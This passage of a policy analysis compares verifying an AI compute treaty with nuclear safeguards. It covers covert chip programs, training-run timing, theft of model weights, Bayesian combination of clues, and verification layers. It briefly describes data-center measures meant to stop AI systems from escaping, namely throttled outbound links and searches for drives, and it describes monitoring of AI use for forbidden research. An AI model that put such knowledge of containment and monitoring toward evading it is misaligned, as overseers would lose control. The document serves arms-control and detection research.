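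Research done by AI could reduce that handicap. Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If each copy needed eight chips, which is probably an overestimate, 500,000 chips could run more than 60,000 copies at once. That is more than most estimates of the number of people who can contribute to frontier research.

Whether those copies could make rapid progress depends on how much extra research effort improves the methods. Economists of AI express this as a number *r*, where doubling the total effort multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. AI researchers could improve themselves faster and faster if *r* is above 1, but the feedback loop fades if it is below 1. Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and thinks most models of this process leave out an important bottleneck. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in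 large ones, so researchers may need to keep scaling up their computing to make progress. That need would hurt a covert program more than its rivals. In the same post, Epoch AI still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve methods 100,000-fold in a year, far more than enough to close a 200-fold gap.

The forecasters assume the deal begins about a year before AI automates coding, and think covert programs would be much more worrying if it began later. A state that hid its chips after AI could already do most research would start its covert program with a copy of that AI. The estimate of more than a decade is therefore plausible for an early deal that lets declared developers keep growing, but unsafe to apply to a late deal or a halt.

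### A fixed level or a lead

Some AI dangers begin at a fixed level of capability. A model that could help a small group make a pandemic virus would be just as dangerous if someone else had a better model, and so would a model that its developers cannot control. Each improvement in efficiency lets a covert developer reach that level with fewer chips, so the number of chips that inspectors can safely miss keeps falling.

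Other dangers depend on having a lead. A state that wants military dominance has to outdo its rivals, and an AI system that finds software flaws is less useful if defenders have already used their own system to find and fix them. A covert program that falls further behind every year poses little danger of this kind, even if it keeps getting more capable.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause great harm itself, help build a model that could, or do either after modification. This threshold is fixed and may be well below superintelligence. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if efficiency rose until a single consumer chip could train such a model. Astral Codex Ten reaches a similar conclusion about a deal between rivals who do not trust each other: once university-grade hardware is enough, either side could hide a few scattered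 supercomputers. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a few decades.

If a treaty lets declared developers advance quickly, a covert program is less likely to take the lead, but the world reaches dangerous levels of AI capability sooner and more methods useful to a covert program leak. A halt has the opposite effects. If governments also dismantled the chip industry, a hidden stock of 100,000 chips might be the largest in the world.

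The danger of a nuclear weapon depends mainly on its absolute destructive power. A state with one crude bomb can destroy a city, even if its rivals have many better ones. As enrichment became more efficient, the older nuclear powers' continued progress did not make a newcomer's first bomb less dangerous.

### From diffusion plants to centrifuges

Gaseous diffusion plants were enormous because each step achieved so little. Pumps pushed uranium gas against a porous barrier, and molecules containing uranium-235 passed through slightly more often. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 could rise by at most 0.43% per stage. Natural uranium has a ratio of about 0.0072 and 90% enriched uranium has a ratio of 9, so even in theory a plant needed at least

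ln(9 ÷ 0.0072) ÷ ln 1.0043 ≈ 1,700 stages.

A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move toward the wall, and each stage might raise the ratio by 30%. By the same calculation, 27 stages would be enough. Real plants need more stages, with many machines working side by side in each, but a centrifuge plant is still far more compact and uses roughly a fiftieth of the electricity for the same amount of enrichment.

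This change made secret enrichment practical for countries that could never have hidden a diffusion plant, but it took time. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, described the design in an American report in 1960. Pakistan was building its secret plant at Kahuta in the late 1970s, after A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. If AI training became three times as efficient every year, its efficiency would rise fiftyfold in about three and a half years.

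Centrifuge plants were easier to hide because they fit in smaller buildings, but investigators adapted by paying more attention to purchases, smuggling networks and people, and they still found Natanz and Fordow early. Investigators might use similar methods to find a covert AI program, though they would have had much less time to develop them.

Enrichment also has a physical minimum that AI training may lack. Turning natural uranium into material for one bomb takes a fixed amount of separation, whichever machine does the work, but nobody knows the minimum computation needed for a dangerous AI model. By one common estimate, a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of a single H100 chip. This loose comparison suggests that today's methods may be far from that minimum.

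### A curve against steps

Allison and Herzog built their model for nuclear programs, but it also shows how quickly searchers can lose an advantage when technology improves faster than institutions do. In the model, concealment improves along a smooth curve and detection improves in jumps. The score for concealment after *t* years is

120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−*gt*)),

where *g* sets the speed of growth and 120 is a ceiling that represents limits on materials. Detection starts at 50 and rises to 55 in year three and 59 in year seven. The first score starts at 20, so searchers have a 30-point lead.

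When the scores are close, a small change in either one sharply changes the chance of catching a program. By the model's formula, that chance is about 98% when the detection score is 10 points ahead and 12% when it is 10 points behind. The formula has a minimum of 10% to allow for a lucky discovery.

| Growth of concealment | Detection falls behind after | Chance of an undetected bomb program within 10 years | Same, with large early upgrades to detection |
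|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (*g* = 0.23) | 6.3 years | 16% | Under 1% |
| Medium (*g* = 0.33) | 4.4 years | 23% | 12% |
| Fast (*g* = 1.19) | 1.1 years | 33% | 32% |

The 33% is close to the highest risk these figures allow. They assume that some state attempts a secret program only once every 20 years on average, so the chance could not exceed about 36% even if detection stayed at its minimum. If states became bolder as detection fell behind, the risk in the fast case would be 76%, or 59% with the upgrades. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection works well when change is slow or moderate, but that when change is fast, governments also have to restrain the technology itself or reduce states' reasons to cheat.

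Most of the numbers were chosen for plausibility, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the contrast between a curve and steps does carry over to AI treaties, which would limit training runs to a fixed number of FLOP and revise the number from time to time. If methods improve threefold a year and negotiators meet every two years, the limit will allow runs nine times as powerful as intended by the time they lower it. If methods improve tenfold a year, the runs will be a hundred times as powerful. Negotiators could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance to lower the limit every year, but they would have to guess the rate.

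### When hiding becomes practical

In the table, hiding counts as practical once a program needs only 10,000 H100s, which is about the point where satellites become unreliable at detecting it. A state could try to hide more chips by dividing them among several sites, so these dates are not the earliest possible. For the cases that depend on a lead, the starting assumption is that declared developers have 100 million H100-equivalents for research, as in Plan A.

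| Where the danger lies | Assumption about methods | When 10,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| At the level of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run | No further improvement | Now, with 9 to 10 months of computing |
| At a level that needs 200,000 chips today | Tenfold improvement a year | In 1.3 years |
| At a level that needs 200,000 chips today | Threefold improvement a year | In 2.7 years |
| At a level that needs 200,000 chips today | Research limits hold improvement to 1.3-fold a year | In 11 years |
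| In a lead over declared developers | Everyone has the same methods, and declared developers keep adding chips | Never |
| In a lead over declared developers | They double their chips yearly with frozen methods, while the covert program's methods improve threefold a year | In about 23 years |
| In a lead over declared developers | The same, but AI research raises the covert program's improvement to tenfold a year | In 5.7 years |

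The threefold and tenfold cases for a fixed level are the most relevant to a halt, and in both, satellites remain a dependable check for only a year or two. The "never" case is the strongest argument for letting declared developers continue, but it doesn't help if the danger begins at a fixed level. In every case, the state still has to get 10,000 chips without leaving a record and find people who will keep quiet. Rising efficiency makes both easier, but more slowly than it shrinks the building, because buying even a few thousand chips can leave a paper trail and a single person can reveal where they are.

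## How much warning there would be

Exposing a covert program helps other governments only if they still have time to stop it. Nuclear inspectors plan their work around estimates of how long each step toward a bomb takes. The early steps of a covert AI program can also take years, but a state could skip them if it already had the chips or stole a finished model.

### Deadlines for noticing missing material

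The IAEA tries to detect the loss of one significant quantity of nuclear material within a set time, which it calls a timeliness goal. The goal is shorter for material closer to being usable in a bomb. The table compares the IAEA's estimates of how long a state would need to make bomb components with the goals listed in NTI's *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020).

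| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
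| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These times assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, practiced on substitute materials and tested the bomb's other parts. NTI explains that the goals also allow for a hidden plant ready to process any material the state diverts. Once the IAEA has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear work, it can accept longer deadlines for that country.

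Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, accepts the IAEA's shortest conversion time, 7 to 10 days, as realistic because Los Alamos probably made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But Cochran rejects the one-month detection goal for the same material, because a well-prepared state could have finished the parts by then. Even a month, Cochran adds, is too short for diplomacy, because the IAEA's staff would still have to write a report and its board would have to take the matter to the UN Security Council.

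### Iran's breakout time

Breakout time, the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, depends on how much enrichment work remains and how fast its centrifuges can do it. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, gives the figures for Iran in Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet written shortly before the 2015 nuclear deal. One bomb's worth takes about 5,000 SWU starting from natural uranium, and Iran's basic centrifuge could do about 1 SWU a year. The 9,000 machines that Iran was running would therefore have needed

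5,000 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 0.56 years,

or six to seven months. Iran could have cut this to three months by starting with its stock of 3.5% enriched uranium, because much of the work was already done.

In 2013, before an interim agreement took effect, Iran's breakout time was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Iran then had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach the 90% used in weapons.

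The 2015 deal limited Iran to 5,060 basic centrifuges for enrichment and a stock of 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. By Heinonen's arithmetic, those centrifuges would need almost exactly a year to enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration also estimated 12 months, after accounting for details this calculation omits, such as the permitted stock.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. By June 2020 the estimates were down to three to six months. Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) records American estimates of as little as one week in March 2022 and "probably less than one week" in May 2025. By then Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%. Enriching it from 60% to 90% takes about 1% of the work of enriching natural uranium to 90%, so the 5,060 centrifuges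 that once needed a year could in principle have finished in about five days.

In June 2025, Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. Officials disagreed about how much time this had gained. The Pentagon said one to two years and Israel said "many years", while IAEA head Rafael Grossi thought Iran could resume enrichment in a "matter of months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. A leaked American intelligence assessment put the setback at a few months, according to Croucher's *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (2026). The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again in February 2026.

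Outsiders now lack the information for a reliable estimate of Iran's breakout time. The IAEA last verified the 60% stock in June 2025, when it was 440.9 kg. That contains

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They also cannot find one of the enrichment plants. Iran declared a plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

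The United States and Israel believe that Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges into a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, by Stephen N R, reports that in mid-November an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not enter the bombed sites until the war had permanently ended. American and Iranian officials have said that Iran has not resumed enrichment. If they are wrong, and Iran has the uranium and a few thousand working centrifuges in one place, it could be about a week from having material for a bomb. It could be many months away if the uranium is under rubble.

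Even the 12-month figure was incomplete, because it covered only declared plants. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government thought Iran was more likely to make bomb material at covert plants.

### From material to a bomb

A state with enough weapons-grade uranium still has to convert it from gas to metal, shape the metal into a core, fit the core into an explosive device and, if it wants a missile warhead, make the device small and sturdy enough to fly. American officials estimated in 2015 and again in 2022 that Iran would need about a year for the work other than enrichment. Iran could do much of this work while enriching uranium, so the estimated total time to a finished bomb under the 2015 deal was also about a year.

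Just before the June 2025 strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could enrich uranium and build a bomb in three to six months, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. After the strikes, they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, and they had not changed it by May 2026.

Between the 2015 deal and May 2025, Iran's breakout time fell about fiftyfold, while the estimated time to build a bomb fell only by a factor of two to four. Treating breakout time as the time to a weapon therefore greatly overstates how much warning was lost. The Arms Control Association adds that a single untested bomb would be of limited use to Iran, and that making several would take longer.

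Governments still have a good reason to watch breakout time. Enrichment needs centrifuge halls, some of which inspectors can visit, but a state can do the remaining work in small workshops that are easier to hide. Once the material leaves an inspected plant, other governments may have months before it becomes a bomb but not know where to look for it.

### The steps of a covert AI program

AI has no equivalent of weapons-grade uranium, so any schedule has to assume a target. Suppose a state wants to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft, using 200,000 H100 chips.

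| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Acquiring the chips | Several months to a year or more |
| Building the site | About 7 months in an existing building, up to 2 years from bare ground |
| Research | Months to years, mostly during the other steps |
| Training run | About 5 months |
| Deployment | Hours to copy the model, weeks to test and adapt it |

A factory takes several months to turn a silicon wafer into finished chips, and large customers may wait longer for their turn. A state that relied on smugglers could need about 11 months to get chips equivalent to 200,000 H100s. That is based on the average rate in Epoch AI's median estimate, in which chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s reached China illegally over about three years.

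Building the site usually takes longest. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in a little under two years. xAI built its Colossus data center much faster because it used an old factory. The company says it installed the first 100,000 chips in 122 days and the next 100,000 in another 92. A covert builder might be slower than a company that could hire openly, or faster if a government gave the project priority for equipment and power.

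Research is the hardest step to estimate. Copying a known method can be quick, as DeepSeek showed when it released its reasoning model five months after OpenAI told officials about its own. A project that needed a new idea might wait years for it. Researchers can work on smaller clusters during construction, so this step may not lengthen the schedule.

Deployment would be quick. If each copy of the model needed eight chips, the 200,000 chips that trained it could start running 25,000 copies almost immediately.

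Because the steps overlap, the whole program would take about two and a half years starting from an empty site. That is longer than the 12-month breakout time under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, and searchers could see the site being built for most of that period.

### How long the training run takes

The length of a training run is the total computation divided by the rate at which the chips do it:

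*T* = *C* ÷ (*N* × *p* × *u*).

Here *C* is the total in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips, *p* is the rated speed of each chip, and *u* is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. For 200,000 chips with a rated speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and 40% use, the run takes

10²⁷ ÷ (2 × 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 145 days. The table repeats the calculation for other clusters and for a smaller run.

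| H100 chips | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 200,000 | 14 days | 145 days |
| 2 million | 1.4 days | 14 days |

A state can therefore shorten the run by using more chips, but it then has a larger site to hide. Spreading the chips across several sites would lower *u* and lengthen the run. Better methods would lower *C*, and a threefold improvement would cut the 145 days to 48.

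The run's length also determines how often inspectors would have to check a declared data center. With monthly visits, they would have at least four chances to notice a forbidden run of 145 days, but they would be there during a 14-day run only about half the time. Monitoring devices that recorded continuously would avoid this problem if someone read the records promptly.

A state could resume a training run elsewhere after inspectors stopped it, because developers save copies of a model as it trains. A run interrupted on day 100 would already have used 69% of its planned computation, so the state would have a head start, much as Iran's uranium enriched to 60% would give it one on its next attempt.

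### When the chips are already there

A state that already has chips and a data center can skip the steps that outsiders are most likely to see. The 200,000-chip run would then take it five months instead of two and a half years. If the data center was already running lawful work, its power use might hardly change when the forbidden run began, so the first sign could come from a monitoring device or an employee. Without either, other governments would get no warning during those five months.

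The danger is greater if a treaty collapses. Astral Codex Ten calls this the biggest risk of moving too slowly under Plan A, and gives the 2015 deal with Iran as a precedent. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it had declared all of them under a treaty and then expelled the inspectors, it could have completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks, assuming the chips worked together at full efficiency. Chips in many separate data centers could not do that, so the run would take longer. Even so, the time needed is much closer to Iran's breakout time in 2025 than to the year it had under the 2015 deal.

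Negotiators could work backward from the warning they wanted, as the 2015 deal did with centrifuges. To make a run of 10²⁷ FLOP take at least a year, a treaty would have to limit each country's usable chips to

*N* = 10²⁷ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷ seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 79,000 H100s.

That is about 4% of China's stock. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to give up the rest, but they might put the chips under joint control or slow the links between chips. A state leaving the treaty would then have to rebuild its clusters first. The limit would also have to fall as methods improved.

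### Stealing a finished model

A thief can skip the training run as well. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, which would take about four and a half hours to copy at a billion bits a second. The thief would then need only enough chips to run the model, perhaps eight for a single copy, and could adapt it with far less computation than the original training took.

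Stealing fissile material would also save a state years, but the theft would leave a gap in the owner's accounts. Copying an AI model leaves the original on the owner's computers, so the owner might not notice the theft for months, if ever. Other governments looking for a secret data center would not find one, because the state would not have built it.

Plan A includes two precautions that would make theft harder, though their main purpose is to stop AI systems from escaping. Guards search everyone who enters or leaves the data center for storage drives, and the outside connections are so slow that sending out a model would take decades. A 2-terabyte model would take 20 years to send at about 25,000 bits a second, roughly half the speed of an old dial-up modem. At that speed, the whole building could send about 500 words of plain text a second, which might be enough for a research site but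 not for one with many customers.

Stealing a model gives a state only what the victim has already made. The stolen model may be dangerous in itself, but a state that wanted to overtake its rivals would still have to improve it, which would take chips and time.

### If AI speeds up its own development

All these schedules are based on progress continuing at roughly its present pace. Arnold's worry in AI Frontiers about sudden breakthroughs applies most strongly to AI that improves itself, with each better version speeding up work on the next.

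A simple example shows how warning could vanish. Suppose that the first doubling of a project's capability takes six months, and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time for any number of doublings is then less than

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months.

A government that noticed the first doubling just as it ended would have less than six months before capability had risen a thousandfold. If it took three months to confirm the doubling, more than half of that time would be gone.

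The usual reply is that computing power sets a minimum time for each step, because even a brilliant AI researcher has to wait for chips to finish testing new ideas and training new models. If no doubling could take less than a month, ten doublings would take about 17 months in the same example. If every doubling took six months, all ten would take five years. A covert program with few chips could need much longer. The AI Futures Project estimates that a state hiding 1.5% of its own compute would need more than a decade, according to Astral Codex Ten.

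This reply is stronger when a program has fewer chips. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 289 days for each training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a project that had to retrain at that scale could not improve quickly. A country using 2 million chips would need a day and a half. Computing power also limits progress less if AI systems find improvements that need no large run, such as better tools or ways of working together. The need for computing power is therefore a good reason to expect warning of a small covert program, but it gives little reason to expect warning when a country openly leaves a treaty with all its chips.

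### Time to confirm and respond

Heinonen argues that breakout time should cover the time needed both to detect a violation and to get the state to comply again. If Iran cheated openly, he expected the IAEA to notice within two weeks and its board to act within another one or two. If Iran tried to hide the work, the first environmental samples would take at least two months to analyze and a second set another month. A dispute over what the rules meant could last much longer.

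Chemical weapons inspections have firmer deadlines on paper. In a challenge inspection, the accused state must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and the inspectors must deliver a final report within 30 days of finishing. But no member state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so these deadlines are untested.

Governments can take much longer to respond to a covert program than to confirm it. An exile group revealed Iran's Natanz site in August 2002, but the UN Security Council didn't impose sanctions until December 2006. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor six months after copying the photographs that confirmed what it was. But governments can move quickly when they feel directly threatened. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba eight days after an American plane photographed Soviet missiles there.

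A response is most effective before the state has produced something it can move. The 2025 strikes wrecked Iran's enrichment plants, but the uranium may have survived in tunnels. Ynet's account suggests that setting the program back much further could require destroying or removing that uranium. Similarly, bombing a data center would stop a training run but would not destroy copies of a finished model kept elsewhere.

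The table shows how much time would be left to respond if confirming the cheating took one month, roughly Heinonen's figure for open cheating, or three months, his figure for concealed cheating. These times are generous because they are calculated as if somebody noticed the work on the day it began. The table uses the same delays for AI because no AI inspectorate has a track record.

| What the state is doing | Time it needs | Left after 1 month | Left after 3 months |
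|---|---|---|---|
| Iran: material for one bomb, 2013 | 2–3 months | 1–2 months | None |
| Iran: material for one bomb, under the 2015 deal | 12 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| Iran: material for one bomb, May 2025 | Under a week | None | None |
| Iran: finished bomb, before the June 2025 strikes | 3–6 months | 2–5 months | 0–3 months |
| Iran: finished bomb, after the strikes | 9–12 months | 8–11 months | 6–9 months |
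| AI: new site, then a 10²⁷ FLOP run on 200,000 chips | About 29 months | 28 months | 26 months |
| AI: same run after fitting out an existing building | About 12 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| AI: same run on chips already installed | About 5 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| AI: same run on 2 million chips already installed | About 2 weeks | None | None |
| AI: copying a stolen model | Hours | None | None |

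Faster inspections would not help much when no time is left, because the state already has nearly everything it needs. The 2015 nuclear deal gained time by reducing Iran's uranium stock and the number of working centrifuges, and limits on usable chips could do the same for AI. Chip limits would not protect against the theft of models, which governments can prevent only by guarding them.

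## How several weak clues add up

A government would rarely recognize a covert AI program from its first visible sign. A new substation, a missing shipment of chips and a researcher who stops publishing can each have many innocent explanations. But a country that shows all three signs deserves more suspicion than a country with only one, and several secret nuclear programs were exposed by combining clues like these. In Syria's case, analysts knew of its dealings with North Korea, a large cube-shaped building and a cooling station before stolen photographs confirmed that the building held a nuclear reactor.

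The strength of a set of clues depends on how much more likely each clue is in a country with a covert program than in a country without one. It also depends on whether the clues are independent or repeat the same evidence.

### From 10% to 96%

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each new clue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the clue is if the claim is true than if it is false.

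Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts start with a 10% chance that a country has a covert AI program, or odds of 1 to 9. They then find five clues: unexplained chip purchases, a large new power connection, cooling equipment at an unlisted site, a group of specialists who have dropped out of sight, and payments to a front company. Each clue is three times likelier if the program exists. If the clues are independent, the odds become

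(1 ÷ 9) × 3⁵ = 27,

which is a probability of 27 ÷ 28, or about 96%. One clue alone would have raised it only to 25%.

| Independent clues found | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the program exists | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |

Analysts also have to count the clues they looked for and did not find. Suppose each clue turns up 60% of the time if there is a program and 20% of the time if there is not. Its absence is then half as likely with a program (40%) as without one (80%), so each failed search halves the odds. A team that found three of the five clues and reported only those would give a probability of 75%. Counting the two failures as well, the odds are

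(1 ÷ 9) × 3³ × (1 ÷ 2)² = 0.75,

or a probability of 43%.

### When five clues are worth two

The five clues in the example are probably not independent. Any large data center needs chips, power and cooling, so an analyst who has found one of these should expect the others, whether or not the work inside is forbidden. A state that was secretly building a lawful military data center might show all five clues. If together they carry only as much information as two independent clues, the odds are

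(1 ÷ 9) × 3² = 1,

and the probability is 50%.

A shared source has the same effect. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims that the country had mobile germ-weapons laboratories relied largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making the story up. Reports that repeated his account could look like separate confirmations.

A fifth clue about hardware adds less evidence than a first clue of a different kind, such as an insider's account of what the chips are used for.

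Nuclear and chemical investigators sometimes find a single clue that is much stronger. A clue that is 243 times likelier if a program exists than if it doesn't is as strong as all five independent clues above combined. A banned nerve agent in a soil sample might be that strong, because it has hardly any innocent explanation. Strong clues can still mislead. For example, some of the highly enriched uranium particles found in Iran probably arrived on imported parts. AI development has few physical clues of this strength. Even a diverted shipment of chips is weak evidence of a covert program, because Epoch AI estimates that traders have smuggled hundreds of thousands of chips into China, and the known smugglers mostly wanted to sell them for a profit.

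### Thousands of ordinary data centers

Identifying the building that houses a covert program takes much more evidence than suspecting a country of having one. Suppose a country has 5,000 lawful data centers and 5 covert ones (both numbers are invented). The odds for any one building start at 1 to 1,000, so even five independent clues bring them only to

(1 ÷ 1,000) × 3⁵ ≈ 0.24,

or a probability of about 20%.

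Analysts could catch more covert sites by acting on fewer clues, but they would raise far more false alarms. The table uses the same rates as before, with each clue appearing at 60% of covert sites and 20% of lawful ones, independently of the others.

| Clues needed for an alarm | Covert sites flagged, out of 5 | Lawful sites flagged, out of 5,000 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
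| At least 2 | 4.6 | 1,314 | 0.3% |
| At least 3 | 3.4 | 290 | 1.2% |
| At least 4 | 1.7 | 34 | 5% |
| All 5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 20% |

These rules could guide a search in stages, though none of them would justify an accusation. Satellite images and purchase records could narrow thousands of candidate buildings down to a few dozen, which spies or inspectors could then examine. With the four-clue rule, inspectors would have about 35 sites to visit but would miss more than half of the covert ones.

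A list of declared sites would help much more. If inspectors had cleared 95% of the lawful data centers, only 250 would remain to cause false alarms. The four-clue rule would then flag about 1.7 covert sites and 1.7 lawful ones, so about half the flagged sites would be covert. Cutting the number of uncleared lawful sites twentyfold would improve the odds that a flagged site is covert by as much as nearly three more independent clues would. The list would not help if the state did the forbidden work at a declared site.

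False alarms make the visibility of data centers less useful to investigators than it appears. Even more buildings look like centrifuge plants than like data centers, but nuclear investigators seldom start by looking at buildings. They have usually followed leads from smuggling networks, defectors or purchases of equipment with few other uses. AI investigators may have to do the same, which would be harder because AI chips have a huge lawful market.

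### Six layers of verification

The most detailed proposal for combining different kinds of evidence about AI is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. It divides verification into four questions:

1. Did the developer produce its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims?
2. Do those models, data and code have the properties that the rules require?
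3. Does the declared work account for everything that known data centers have done?
4. Does anyone have a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips?

The proposal then sets out six layers of verification, each with its own way of answering all four questions.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed traces of what they ran | Inspectors may not trust the supplier, and may need to replace insecure chips |
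| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters estimate total computing, while trusted computers rerun samples of declared work | Engineers have not solved some of the technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in private | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
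| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepts and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Satellite images and public information only supplement the six layers.

In principle, each complete layer could verify compliance on its own, and a cheat would have to defeat all six. Suppose that each has a 50% chance of catching a violation (an invented figure). Six independent layers would together have a

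1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98%

chance of catching it. But the study calls the layers only "largely independent", and they may be less so when a state hides a whole site. To find hidden chips, the three hardware layers would depend mainly on tracking chips from the factory, so a chip missing from the records might escape all of them. Strict security could likewise silence whistleblowers, coach the staff whom inspectors interview, and keep foreign spies out. If the hardware layers succeed or fail together, and so do the three that depend on people, the chance of catching the violation falls to

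1 − 0.5² = 75%.

The layers would also become available at different times. Governments could start using whistleblowers, interviews and spies with relatively little preparation, but a cheat could probably get around the hardware layers until researchers made substantial progress. An early treaty would therefore rely most on the first three, which a loyal, frightened staff could defeat.

Refusing to cooperate can also count as evidence. According to the study, a treaty could treat refusal as a violation in itself, or presume that a state refusing to cooperate is hiding something, as nuclear inspectors do. Investigators would then need only enough evidence to justify an inspection, rather than proof of what a site is for. The presumption is weaker if states with nothing to hide often refuse too, as Iraq's case suggests.

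### Eight ways to look for a covert project

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* sorts its 28 mechanisms by target. Twelve apply to declared organizations, five to the use of declared chips, and three to stopping dangerous methods or models from spreading. The other eight apply to covert projects, in this order of priority:

1. Whistleblowers
2. Intelligence gathering on known high-risk people and organizations
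3. Intelligence gathering to identify unknown ones
4. Interviews with researchers and officials
5. International search warrants and inspections
6. Public emphasis on compliance by national leaders
7. Polygraphs and other lie detection
8. Sting operations

The ranking is an informal judgment that weighs effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost privacy and the research still needed. It does not measure each method's chance of finding a project. Under number six, leaders would declare that joining a covert project is a serious offense, even when a superior orders it, and encourage people to report one. This is not verification in the usual sense. The precedent is a 1973 directive in which the head of the CIA ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

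Several of the eight sources of evidence could lead investigators to others. Financial records might show that an unknown company was renting chips or hiring specialists, so investigators would know whom to interview. Suspicious answers might then justify a search warrant. The paper suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve warrants. Researchers tend to write down their ideas and results, so a search might turn up written records that satellites couldn't detect.

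These methods could fail against very small projects, which leave few clues to combine. The paper cites an estimate that about half the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. It identifies no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. But a project trying to advance the frontier would probably need to run larger experiments, using enough chips to make it easier to detect.

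### Would a running project stay hidden?

The AI Futures Project has published the most explicit estimate of whether a covert AI project could succeed. In a comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, its team gives a covert project about a 10% chance of building AI that matches top human experts before 2040 without being detected, assuming that the United States and China had made the deal described in Plan A.

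That does not mean a 90% chance of detection, because a project could also fail by being too slow. The comment gives three reasons to expect failure. The project would struggle to stay hidden. Its staff would find it hard to use publicly available expert-level AI for forbidden research, because monitors would be watching for that. Even if the state had prepared well, the project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

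Having less computing power also makes exposure more likely, because the project has to stay secret for longer. Larsen gives the team's best guess that cutting research compute tenfold makes AI's acceleration of its own development six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship held for a thirtyfold cut, progress would be

6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 14

times slower. Work that would take a leading laboratory one year would take the covert project 14. If the project had an invented 10% chance of exposure each year, it would have a 90% chance of staying hidden for one year but only a 23% chance of doing so for 14. Using the ends of Larsen's range, the work would take between 6 and 22 years, and the chance of staying hidden throughout would be between about 51% and 10%.

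The yearly chance of exposure would probably change over time. It might fall, because a project that has survived for ten years may have found a way of hiding that still works. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, however, one commenter gave reasons to expect it to rise during a long halt. New leaders or staff might change their minds and talk, the owners of hidden chips might be tempted to sell them to a buy-back program, and intelligence agencies would keep accumulating information.

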